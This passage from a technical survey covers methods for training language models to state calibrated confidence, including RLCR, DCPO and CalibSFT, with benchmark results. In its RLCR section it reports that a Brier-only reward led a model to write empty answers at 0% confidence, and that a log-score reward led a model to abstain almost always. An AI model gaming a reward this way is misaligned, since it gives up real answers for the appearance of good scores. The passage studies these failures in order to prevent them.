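$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(\mathbf{q}, Z) = \sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i\left(\frac{i}{N} - p\right)^2 + p(1-p)$$

As with the ordinary Brier score, only the first term depends on what the model writes. This term is a weighted average of squared distances from $p$, so it is smallest when all the weight is on the level closest to $p$. With $p = 0.6$, always writing "60%" gives an expected loss of 0.24, while the mixture of "100%" and "0%" gives 0.48. The loss is therefore proper for written confidence, up to rounding. The trainer doesn't have to estimate $p$, but still needs known solutions to mark the answers.

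Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA and tested them on that dataset and four others.

| Model | ECE on HotpotQA, before → after | AUROC on HotpotQA, before → after | Average ECE on all five, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.69 → 0.74 | 0.277 → 0.108 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.69 → 0.72 | 0.378 → 0.287 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.52 → 0.79 | 0.439 → 0.188 |

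Qwen remained badly calibrated even on the kind of question it had trained on. It answered 29% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, so stating 29% confidence in every answer would have given it an ECE close to zero. The proof shows which confidence minimises the loss, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to state it in a short training run.

Llama could already separate many right answers from wrong ones, and ConfTuner mostly trained it to write confidence numbers that better matched its accuracy. P(True), which needs no training, ranked the untrained model's answers almost as well as ConfTuner's written confidence did, with an average AUROC of 0.67 for both. On TriviaQA, P(True) ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.77 against 0.68. But its calibration was worse, with an average ECE of 0.343 against ConfTuner's 0.108.

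Those numbers depended on the training questions. Llama trained on GSM8K maths problems had an ECE of 0.231 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.041 for the version trained on HotpotQA. On GSM8K, the GSM8K-trained version had the lower ECE, at 0.075 compared with 0.128. Llama's accuracy fell on all five datasets, by up to 4 percentage points.

The trained Llama could also estimate confidence in another model's answers. Its estimates for GPT-4o's answers had a lower average ECE than GPT-4o's own stated confidence (0.097 against 0.164) and a slightly higher AUROC (0.63 against 0.59). The trained Llama had no access to GPT-4o's internal state, so part of what it learned must apply to questions and answers in general.

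### Training reasoning and self-assessment together

Fine-tuning can also improve a model's reasoning. In a method called STaR, a model repeatedly samples solutions and trains on those that reach the right answer, so it gets no training examples of wrong solutions. *EPICAR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) uses the wrong solutions too. In each round, the model trains to reproduce its right solutions and to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a given solution is right, using both right and wrong ones.

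The confidence score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", so it is closer to P(True) than to a percentage the model writes in its answer. It also avoids the problem with cross-entropy, because a probability of 0.6 for "yes" directly represents 60% confidence.

Yeom and colleagues ran three rounds on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, and also tested the models on GSM8K, which they had not trained on. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

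| Training | MATH accuracy | MATH ECE | MATH AUROC | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K ECE | GSM8K AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 0.196 | 0.73 | 85.9% | 0.215 | 0.65 |
| Right solutions only | 49.5% | 0.179 | 0.71 | 88.0% | 0.215 | 0.68 |
| EPICAR | 49.8% | 0.131 | 0.80 | 89.5% | 0.364 | 0.72 |

Adding self-assessment improved the ranking on both datasets without reducing accuracy, but it made calibration on GSM8K much worse. Only 10.5% of the answers were wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.105 of the 0.364 ECE, and the rest must be underconfidence. As with GPT-3 on Multi-answer, the model had learned its confidence levels on harder questions and applied them to easier ones.

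Smaller models had mixed results even on MATH. Qwen3-1.7B's AUROC improved from 0.41 to 0.64, but its ECE worsened from 0.101 to 0.297. The Brier score of Llama's 3-billion-parameter model improved from 0.216 to 0.097, but the model solved only 8.6% of the problems, and always stating 8.6% confidence would have scored better, at 0.078.

### Confidence labels that change the reasoning

EPICAR trains the reasoning deliberately, but Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) found in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* that training on confidence alone can also change how a model reasons. They sampled ten solutions to each GSM8K training question and used the share that matched the known answer as the confidence target. They call this a self-consistency label, but it measures how often the model is correct. Targets based only on agreement between samples need no known answers. The loss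 covered only the confidence tokens, so it did not reward any particular way of reasoning.

Calibration improved for both trained models. For Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, ECE fell from 0.207 to 0.057 and AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.81. The model also wrote longer solutions, and by GPT-4.1's count, 20% of its outputs included some form of self-checking, such as "let me double-check", up from under 1.5% before training. The checks and the longest solutions were concentrated in low-confidence answers.

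Accuracy rose as well, from 68.7% to 71.3% on GSM8K and from 41.2% to 56.6% on MATH-500, a selection of harder problems the model had not trained on. The second model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, gained less than 2 percentage points on each.

The same weights produce the reasoning and the confidence, so a loss on the confidence tokens can affect the text before them. Jang and colleagues don't establish why the effect takes the form of checking. To test whether the labels mattered, they replaced them with random ones. Accuracy then fell back by 2.1 percentage points and solutions became 49 tokens shorter, which removed most of the change on GSM8K. ECE rose by only 0.05, remaining at about half its original value. Some of the improvement in ECE may therefore have come from teaching the model to state lower confidence.

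The trained model had similar calibration curves whether it stated its confidence before or after reasoning. This is consistent with its confidence targets, which were set per question and so rewarded it for recognising difficult questions but not for spotting a flawed solution. Training with the confidence prompt before the reasoning lowered accuracy, most of all when no penalty kept the reasoning close to the original model's.

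### Targets that go out of date

Supervision works well for teaching a model the scale and range of its confidence. The trainer chooses the numbers, so a target of 10% can appear in the training text even if the model has never stated anything so low. This avoids the limit that a narrow confidence prior places on reinforcement learning. Supervision can also require little data and compute. ConfTuner needed 2,000 marked answers and four minutes of training on four graphics processors.

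The main weakness is that the targets describe the model that produced them. Finlay and colleagues note that a success rate estimates what the current model can do, not the intrinsic difficulty of the question. If later training raises the success rate on a question from 60% to 90%, a model that still states 60% confidence is underconfident by 30 percentage points, which adds 0.09 to its expected Brier score.

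Correctness labels on individual answers stay valid longer, because a wrong answer is wrong whichever model wrote it. But a changed model makes different mistakes, which the stored examples may no longer resemble.

Confidence training can make its own targets out of date by changing the model's accuracy. Jang and colleagues, for example, used labels from a model less accurate than their final one. Yeom and colleagues reduce the problem by sampling and marking new solutions in each of their three rounds, though the model still changes within a round. None of these experiments measures how quickly calibration worsens when the targets stay fixed. Reinforcement learning goes further than EPICAR by marking new answers throughout training, so its targets stay close to the current model.

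## Rewarding calibrated confidence with reinforcement learning

Training confidence with reinforcement learning requires a reward that depends on both the answer and the stated confidence. A badly chosen reward can encourage deliberately wrong answers, because the model can predict perfectly that they will be wrong. Damani and colleagues designed a reward that avoids this problem and called the method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). Later papers use RLCR as a standard comparison, including work on training confidence at intermediate steps.

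### Adding the Brier score to the correctness reward

Under RLCR, the model writes its reasoning, an answer, a short analysis of what could be wrong, and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $z = 1$ for a right answer and $z = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

At 90% confidence, the reward is 0.99 for a right answer and −0.81 for a wrong one. At 10% confidence, it is 0.19 for a right answer and −0.01 for a wrong one.

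If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected Brier loss is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$. Subtracting it from the expected correctness reward $p$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,R = p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when the model states its true chance of being right, which leaves an average reward of $p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If the model states its confidence honestly, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09.

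The Brier score alone would not have this effect. Its expected value for an honest report is $-p(1-p)$, which is zero whether the answer is sure to be right or sure to be wrong. Damani and colleagues tried this reward on a model that had already learned to answer HotpotQA questions. The model wrote empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, so its accuracy fell to zero while its ECE and Brier score were perfect.

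The Brier term can have as much weight as the correctness term, but any more would make some honest attempts earn less than a deliberate error. If it counted double, for example, an honest answer would earn $2p^2 - p$, which is negative when $p$ is between 0 and 0.5, while a deliberate error with 0% confidence would earn 0.

### Why the logarithmic score fails in the same role

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, but it brings the incentive for deliberate errors back. With a correctness reward of 1, an honest answer earns on average

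$$p + p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

An answer that is sure to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, scores 0. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct, given with 50% confidence, scores 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193 on average. An honest attempt therefore scores better than a deliberate mistake only when its chance of being correct is above about 65%.

Damani and colleagues derive a general condition. Let $S(q, z)$ be the loss from a proper scoring rule and $\lambda$ the reward for a right answer. The likelier answer always wins if

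$$S(p, 1) - S(p, 0) \le \lambda \quad \text{for every } p$$

For the Brier score the left side is $1 - 2p$, which never exceeds 1. For the logarithmic score it is $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so no finite $\lambda$ is large enough.

They also tested this on a guessing game. Qwen2.5-7B saw up to five draws from a random source with five possible outcomes and had to predict the next draw. The prompt allowed it to answer −1 with 0% confidence if it was really unsure. Under the logarithmic score, the model soon gave that answer nearly every time, and its accuracy was zero. It kept guessing under the Brier score and was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02.

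On HotpotQA, however, the logarithmic version did not collapse. It reached 59.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.07, slightly worse than the Brier version on both. In the guessing game, the prompt had included the escape route and the chance of success was low. A model answering ordinary questions would have to discover the escape route itself, and would gain little from it on questions it can usually answer.

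### Question answering with missing evidence

The main experiment trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the examples contained both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, a third contained one, and a third contained neither, so the model often had a visible reason to be unsure. Training used GRPO with 32 responses per question, but without the division by the standard deviation of the rewards.

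The main test used questions with both paragraphs present. Damani and colleagues also tested the models on six other datasets, covering trivia, maths, science and everyday knowledge. The classifier in the table is a second 7-billion-parameter model they trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other datasets, accuracy | Other datasets, ECE | Other datasets, AUROC |
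|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The ECE of 0.37 after correctness-only training is what a model with 63% accuracy would get by always claiming certainty. RLCR removed nearly all of that error, and accuracy was 0.9 percentage points lower. RLCR also improved discrimination, but by less. Its Brier score was 0.21, while giving every answer a confidence of 62.1% would have scored 0.235.

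On the other datasets, correctness-only training made calibration worse, while RLCR roughly halved the original error, though its average gap of 0.21 is still large. The average also hides differences between datasets. The correctness-only model stated between 85% and 100% confidence on every dataset, so it looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, where all the methods were right about 90% of the time.

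Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward, and a smaller part came from the written analysis. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.03 to 0.09 and shortened its average response from 249 tokens to 113. Asking the correctness-only model to write such an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Mathematics and other starting models

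For maths, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 problems with numerical answers and averaged its results over three test sets. Correctness-only training reached 72.9% accuracy, with an ECE of 0.26 and an AUROC of 0.47. RLCR had almost the same accuracy, 72.7%, but a lower ECE of 0.10 and a higher AUROC of 0.67. The separate classifier matched RLCR's ECE and had a better AUROC, 0.78, so RLCR's main advantage over it on these problems was that it didn't need a second model.

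RLCR's maths analyses were mostly generic and seldom mentioned particular steps. The researchers therefore tried a short round of supervised fine-tuning before RLCR, on 500 of the model's solutions with analyses by DeepSeek-R1 but no confidence numbers. This raised RLCR's AUROC to 0.78 and lowered its ECE to 0.08. But accuracy on non-maths datasets dropped to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a line to the prompt warning against this brought accuracy back up to 49.8%.

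RLCR worked less well on HotpotQA with other starting models. With OLMo-2-7B, ECE was 0.09, compared with 0.38 after correctness-only training, but the Brier score of 0.24 was no better than that of a constant forecast. With Qwen3-8B, ECE was 0.23 and AUROC was only 0.58, up from 0.53 before training. The Brier score was 0.28, clearly worse than a constant forecast. Oddly, Qwen3-8B did better on the six datasets it hadn't trained on, with an ECE of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.71.

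### Combining answers by their stated confidence

A common way to raise accuracy is to sample several answers and take the most common one. Damani and colleagues instead weighted each answer's vote by its stated confidence. Suppose three of five samples give one answer at 30% confidence each, and the other two give a different answer at 80% each. The first answer wins a plain vote by three to two, but the second wins the weighted vote by 1.6 to 0.9.

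With the RLCR model trained on HotpotQA, weighting votes by stated confidence was more accurate on average over seven datasets than plain voting, choosing the single most confident answer, or weighting votes by the probability of the generated text. This method needs no extra model because the responses already include the confidence values.

Sampling can also check whether a model's confidence is coherent. If only one answer to a question can be right, the model's confidence in the different answers should add up to no more than 1. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's totals clustered near 1. On unfamiliar datasets they often exceeded 1, so the model still had high confidence in answers that contradicted each other. The correctness-only model's totals were further above 1.

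### Training confidence separately from the answer

RLCR gives each response a single reward that covers both the answer and the confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* (Stangel, Bani-Harouni and colleagues, 2025) trains only the confidence, using a version of the logarithmic score that caps the loss for a confident mistake. If the training can't change the answer, the chance $p$ that the answer is correct is fixed, so the model has no incentive to make deliberate errors. A proper score then only has to bring the stated confidence $q$ close to $p$.

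Damani and colleagues tested a version of this idea by taking the model from correctness-only training and applying the Brier reward only to its analysis and confidence. Accuracy on HotpotQA stayed at 62.0% and ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53. They suspect that correctness-only training had left the model with too little variety in its outputs to learn from.

Wang and colleagues got better results when they reran *Rewarding Doubt* on Qwen3-8B. The method averaged an AUROC of 0.81 and an ECE of 0.17 over eight maths benchmarks, close to RLCR's 0.82 and 0.14 in the same study. Separate training can therefore teach discrimination, at least with some starting models.

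A simpler alternative is to reward abstention. Damani and colleagues tried a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. ECE on HotpotQA was still 0.31. This reward only trains the model to judge whether its chance of being right is above or below 50%.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, train answers and confidence in the same run but give them separate rewards. In their method, DCPO, the reasoning and answer tokens earn 1 or 0 for correctness. The confidence tokens earn

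$$-\,\bigl|\,q - \bigl(\lambda g + (1-\lambda)z\bigr)\bigr|$$

where $g$ is the share of right answers among the responses sampled for that question and $\lambda$ sets the mix between $g$ and the individual mark. GRPO computes an advantage for each reward, and each advantage updates only its own tokens.

Suppose a model answers the same question correctly four times, stating 90% confidence in three responses and 30% in the fourth. RLCR gives the first three a reward of 0.99 and the fourth 0.51. Because the fourth reward is below the mean, the update makes that response less probable, including its correct reasoning. Under DCPO, all four earn the same separate correctness reward, so the update changes only the stated confidence.

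DCPO's confidence reward is also flawed, because it uses absolute error, which is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose the model gets a question right 60% of the time and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The target confidence is then 0.8 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones. A model that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones should give a confidence of 0.6, the average target. But the expected absolute error is lowest at 0.8, the more common target, where it is 0.20, compared with 0.24 at 0.6. Ma and colleagues' proof that their approach leads to calibrated confidence assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, so it doesn't apply to this reward.

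The mixed target still worked better in their tests than either part alone. Averaged over five maths benchmarks, ECE was 0.128 with the mixture, 0.138 with only individual marks and 0.209 with only the group's success rate.

### Whether calibration costs accuracy

Damani and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy from RLCR. Ma and colleagues report a trade-off between accuracy and calibration, and argue that it follows from combining the two goals. Their proof concerns a model that is overconfident on a question but more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. For example, it might be right in four of ten attempts, stating 95% confidence when right and 85% when wrong. Its average confidence would then be 89%, far above its 40% accuracy. Making the right attempts more common would raise average confidence further, and lowering that average by favouring the less confident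 attempts would make wrong answers more common.

This is consistent with the RLCR theorem, which describes the best possible end point, while the conflict concerns one update from an overconfident start. The conflict also applies only loosely to RLCR. The proof of the conflict treats confidence as a fixed feature of each response and compares a question's average confidence with its average accuracy. RLCR compares each response with its own outcome, and the model can learn to write a different number after the same answer. RLCR also never rewards a wrong response more than a right one, since right answers earn between 0 and 1 and wrong answers between −1 and 0. Interference is still possible in cases like the four right answers above.

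The measured differences are mostly small:

| Study | Starting model | Tests | Correctness-only accuracy | RLCR accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Three maths sets | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Five maths sets | 57.4% | 56.5% |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Three coding sets | 51.4% | 48.2% |
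| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Eight maths sets | 64.2% | 65.3% |

For the maths tests of Ma and colleagues, the table gives the correctness-only model's accuracy when it had to state its confidence, as RLCR did. That model scored 60.4% when the researchers instead read its confidence from token probabilities. RLCR's accuracy is therefore 0.9 or 3.9 percentage points lower, depending on the comparison. DCPO provides stronger evidence for a trade-off. It also states its confidence but reached 60.8%, and removing the separation lowered this to 57.3%.

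The largest loss in maths was on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where RLCR scored 32.8% and correctness-only training scored 40.0%, a gap of about two of the exam's 30 problems. Wang and colleagues started from the same model and trained on the same collection of problems, but found the opposite on this exam, with RLCR scoring 59.5% and correctness-only training 52.9%. On maths overall, they found RLCR slightly more accurate than DCPO, at 65.3% against 64.7%, and about one percentage point more accurate than correctness-only training. They ran correctness-only training just once, so RLCR's small lead over it is weak evidence of a benefit.

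One difference between the two studies might explain the disagreement. In their RLCR runs, Wang and colleagues discarded questions whose sampled answers were all right or all wrong, so a group of four right answers with different confidence levels would not have been used to update the model. Neither study tested whether this filtering matters.

The evidence suggests that rewarding calibration reduces accuracy little, if at all, on maths and question answering. The effect on coding is less certain. RLCR was less accurate than correctness-only training on all three coding benchmarks, by up to 5.3 percentage points, and the other two studies didn't test code.

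### Confidence values the model rarely tries

The RLCR theorem identifies the confidence level that earns the most reward, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Wang and colleagues argue in their September 2026 paper that training often won't, because a model with a narrow confidence prior rarely outputs the lower values it would need.

They make this precise by treating confidence as a choice among a fixed list of values. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model writes value $i$, $u_i$ the expected reward for it, and $J$ the average reward over all values. Each $\pi_i$ depends on a score $\eta_i$, called a logit, which training adjusts. The gradient for that score is

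$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

A rare value has a small $\pi_i$, so it gets a small push even if it would get a much higher reward than the others. Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the model writes "95%" with probability 0.98 and "40%" with probability 0.02. The push toward "40%" is about 0.006. If the model wrote both values equally often, the push would be about 0.076, nearly 13 times as large. In a group of eight responses, "40%" has only a 15% chance of appearing at all.

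Wang and colleagues observed this pattern when they trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with RLCR, DCPO and another method, CoCA. During training, ECE fell from around 0.25 to 0.08–0.14, but AUROC also fell, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. On average, the eight responses to a question contained fewer than 5.3 different confidence values. The models had lowered their confidence overall without getting better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

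The trained models' confidence also fell too little on harder problems. RLCR's accuracy was 90.8% on MATH-500 and 51.8% on MinervaMath, a harder set. That is a drop of about 39 percentage points, but its average confidence dropped by only 9.7 points. On MinervaMath, average confidence was 23 points above accuracy.

But the same paper's final benchmark results are more favourable to RLCR. Its average AUROC over eight maths sets was 0.82, up from 0.72 before training. The gain varied widely. AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.62 on MinervaMath and from 0.82 to 0.94 on the 2024 AIME. Wang and colleagues don't explain why the training curves and the benchmarks disagree. If the curves describe the training batches, part of the reason may be that the easiest and hardest questions were discarded. Without those questions, confidence that only tracks difficulty can't produce a high AUROC.

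Damani and colleagues had also seen AUROC rise on HotpotQA, from 0.54 to 0.69, with Qwen2.5-7B. The model was badly overconfident before training too, yet after RLCR it used the whole range of confidence, with many answers between 40% and 80%. So training can find lower confidence values even when the model starts out overconfident. The larger groups may have helped, because with 32 responses per question, a confidence value that the model states with probability 0.02 has a 48% chance of appearing at least once. The missing paragraphs also gave the model an obvious cue for doubt. Starting from Qwen3-8B, the model Wang and colleagues mainly used, Damani and colleagues saw AUROC rise by only 0.05 on HotpotQA, which fits the idea that the starting model matters.

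### Widening the range before reinforcement learning

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose CalibSFT, a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 responses to each of about 37,000 maths problems and replaced the confidence stated in each response with a target. As in DCPO, the target combines the question's success rate with the mark of the individual answer. CalibSFT weights the two equally.

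With an equal mix, the average target over all responses to a question equals the success rate, so the mixture doesn't bias the model's overall confidence on that question. Right answers also get a target of at least 0.5 and wrong answers at most 0.5, so a right answer never gets a lower target than a wrong one, even when its question is harder. Putting more weight on the success rate could reverse this order.

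The mixture pulls confidence in individual answers toward the question's average. If an answer has features that give it an 80% chance of being right on a question with a 60% success rate, its average target is about 70%. Wang and colleagues accept this bias because the mixed target is much less noisy than a mark of 0 or 1. Reinforcement learning can then correct the bias.

CalibSFT also balances the training examples. Many problems were solved in every attempt or in none, so 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1. To correct this, CalibSFT draws 349 examples for each of 100 target values. The model learns confidence from both correct and incorrect responses, but learns reasoning only from correct ones. A version trained only on the confidence tokens solved 43.6% of the maths problems, down from 59.3% before fine-tuning. Other methods that train confidence separately may also reduce accuracy.

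Starting from CalibSFT improved average calibration and discrimination for all five reinforcement learning methods tested. The table shows three of them with and without CalibSFT.

| Method | Maths ECE | Maths AUROC | Other tasks, ECE | Other tasks, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.145 → 0.086 | 0.82 → 0.86 | 0.312 → 0.182 | 0.69 → 0.71 |
| *Rewarding Doubt* | 0.169 → 0.143 | 0.81 → 0.87 | 0.240 → 0.189 | 0.70 → 0.74 |
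| DCPO | 0.122 → 0.104 | 0.78 → 0.85 | 0.324 → 0.173 | 0.68 → 0.73 |

Average accuracy also rose slightly, by 1.2 percentage points on maths and 1.5 on other tasks. On MinervaMath, RLCR's AUROC increased from 0.62 to 0.73 and its ECE fell from 0.23 to 0.12. ECE remained high on some datasets, such as NQOpen, a set of factual questions, where it fell from 0.52 to 0.31.

Each stage corrected faults in the other. After CalibSFT alone, the model was badly underconfident on easy GSM8K problems, with an ECE of 0.31, probably because the balanced examples contained far more low confidence targets than was appropriate for those problems. RLCR then reduced the ECE to 0.03. On non-maths tasks, CalibSFT alone lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61, and RLCR then raised it to 0.71.

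Better confidence estimates also let the models answer more questions within a fixed error limit. Wang and colleagues used half of the maths problems to set a confidence threshold for each model that guaranteed, with 95% confidence, that no more than 10% of the accepted answers would be wrong. On the other half, the RLCR model could answer 31% of the problems without CalibSFT and 63% with it. On non-maths tasks, none of the five original methods could answer any questions even with a 20% error limit, while the CalibSFT versions answered 17% to 23%.

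These results fit the exploration argument but don't isolate the effect of exploration, because CalibSFT both widens the range of confidence values the model gives and teaches it which values suit which answers. One could separate the two effects by running reinforcement learning from a model fine-tuned on the unbalanced targets. Wang and colleagues trained such a model, and 76% of its confidence values were at the extremes, compared with 14% for the balanced version. But they compared the two models only before reinforcement learning, when the unbalanced one had a slightly better AUROC (0.82 against 0.80) and Brier score (0.166 against 0.173).

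CalibSFT also uses extra computing time. Sampling the 50 responses per question took about 147 hours of processor time, more than the 127 hours for RLCR, although other training runs can reuse the samples. Fine-tuning added about nine hours.

### Confidence within long answers

A single confidence number is of little use for a long answer, such as a biography in which some claims are right and others wrong. *LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train models to include a confidence score for each statement within the text. This is harder to supervise than a maths problem because there is no single known answer to compare with the text, so the statements have to be graded individually.

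Wang and colleagues tried similar grading on maths problems. A language model gave each solution a grade from 0 to 10 for its answer and reasoning, and they used the grades as confidence targets for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model had an AUROC of 0.71 and a Brier score of 0.32 on maths benchmarks, compared with 0.80 and 0.18 for the model trained on the mixed target. LoVeC uses reinforcement learning on long-form text, so this was not a test of LoVeC itself, but it does illustrate the risk that a model trained with a judge will learn to state confidence that reflects the judge's mistakes.

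## How answer consistency becomes a training signal

Supervised targets and calibration rewards need known answers or a judge that stands in for them, and for many questions a trainer has neither. The model can still answer such a question repeatedly, and the agreement among its answers roughly indicates how likely they are to be right. Researchers first used this agreement to choose an answer, then to estimate confidence, and later as a training target for models to predict.

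### Taking the commonest answer

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced self-consistency, which samples several reasoning traces for one question and takes the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. In one example, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model has to find the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B subtracted only the first 20 miles and answered 40. Two sampled traces reached the correct answer, 25, through different steps. With 40 samples per question, self-consistency raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4% without further training.

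The size of the majority is also informative. If $a_1, \dots, a_m$ are the final answers and $\hat a$ is the commonest one, the agreement rate is

$$r = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}(a_i = \hat a)$$

On GSM8K, this rate of agreement was highly correlated with accuracy, so Wang, Wei and colleagues suggested treating low agreement as a sign of low confidence. The probabilities PaLM assigned to whole traces were less useful because they were nearly equal. Weighting each vote by them gave 74.1% accuracy, about the same as a plain count.

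An agreement rate measured from a few samples tends to be too high because $\hat a$ is whichever answer happened to come up most in those samples. A model that gives each of two answers half the time has a true rate of 0.5, but with ten samples the measured rate averages 0.62.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Counting works for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore sample ten answers and sort them into groups by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question, which another language model judges. If $p_k$ is the probability that an answer falls in group $k$, the semantic entropy is

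$$\text{SE} = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

The main version estimates $p_k$ from token probabilities. A simpler version uses the share of samples in each group and performed about as well. The entropy is zero if all the answers mean the same thing. If seven of ten answers say Paris and three say Rome, the entropy is 0.61. If the other three each name a different city, it is 0.94, although the agreement rate is 0.7 in both cases.

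Farquhar and colleagues tested the measure on 30 combinations of models and question sets, using models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Its average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without the grouping, 0.70 for P(True) with worked examples, and 0.69 for a classifier trained on the model's activations. The grouping sometimes fails. When a model gave the launch date of BSkyB's digital service as "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others, the method put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable.

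Entropy isn't a probability, so a trainer has to convert it before using it as a confidence target. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) does this, then uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for stating an uncertainty close to the converted value. Like *Rewarding Doubt*, it leaves the answer fixed and trains only the uncertainty. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) uses the spread of ten answers to set a confidence level, then trains the model on sentences hedged to match that level instead of on a number.

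### The assumptions behind agreement

Both measures assume that correct samples agree with each other and that incorrect ones mostly don't. This is plausible for many problems, because there is usually one right answer and many possible wrong ones. But suppose a model answers each of two questions correctly in 40% of samples. On the first question, its errors are spread evenly over six wrong answers, so the right answer wins the vote with an agreement rate of 0.4. On the second, its errors are all the same wrong answer, which wins with an agreement rate of 0.6. The model is equally accurate on both questions, but its agreement rate is higher on the one where the winning answer is wrong.

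Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulations" for errors that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They state that semantic entropy doesn't help with errors a model makes consistently, for instance because it learned a common misconception. These consistent errors are the main weakness of the approach.

Using the agreement rate directly as a confidence also assumes that, for example, answers with 70% agreement are right 70% of the time. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The assumption held well for base models, which have only been trained to predict text, when they answered in a word or a sentence. It did not hold reliably for instruction-tuned models, or for base models that reasoned step by step before answering.

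Nakkiran and colleagues base their explanation on the loss that base models minimise. Suppose a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on some set of questions, but that answer is right for only 60% of them. Making the answer slightly less probable would lower the loss, and training should find this easy improvement. But the model can only make this correction if it can predict, before it writes anything, how its answers will be distributed. Step-by-step reasoning makes that difficult because the answer depends on reasoning the model hasn't written yet. Instruction tuning introduces other objectives, which give the model no reason to stay calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no such improvements remain. They support the claim that training finds these improvements with experiments and weaker theoretical results.

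This complicates confidence training because the models people want to calibrate are mostly instruction-tuned and reason before they answer. Their raw agreement rates may rank answers well but still be too high or too low as confidence estimates.

### Teaching a model to predict its agreement

Sampling dozens of answers to every question takes a lot of compute. In *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) do this sampling only during training, and teach the model to predict from a single response how consistent the sampled answers would be. Their method, Self-Calibration, uses no known correct answers.

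They took 2,000 questions from each of nine datasets, covering maths, science and everyday reasoning, and sampled 32 responses to each question. After each response they asked the model, "Is the answer correct? (Yes/No)", and recorded the probability it gave to the token "Yes". This probability is a form of P(True). The model never writes its confidence as a number, so a user can see that confidence only with access to token probabilities.

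The training target combines the self-ratings with the agreement among answers. If response $i$ of $N$ gives answer $y_i$ and has self-rating $c_i$, the target for an answer $a$ is its share of all the self-ratings:

$$\text{SSC}(a) = \frac{c_1\,\mathbf{1}(y_1 = a) + \dots + c_N\,\mathbf{1}(y_N = a)}{c_1 + \dots + c_N}$$

where SSC stands for soft self-consistency. Suppose five responses give the answers A, A, A, B and B, with self-ratings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. The ratings for A add up to 2.4 and all five add up to 3.0, so A gets a target of 0.8 and B gets 0.2. Plain agreement would give A only 0.6.

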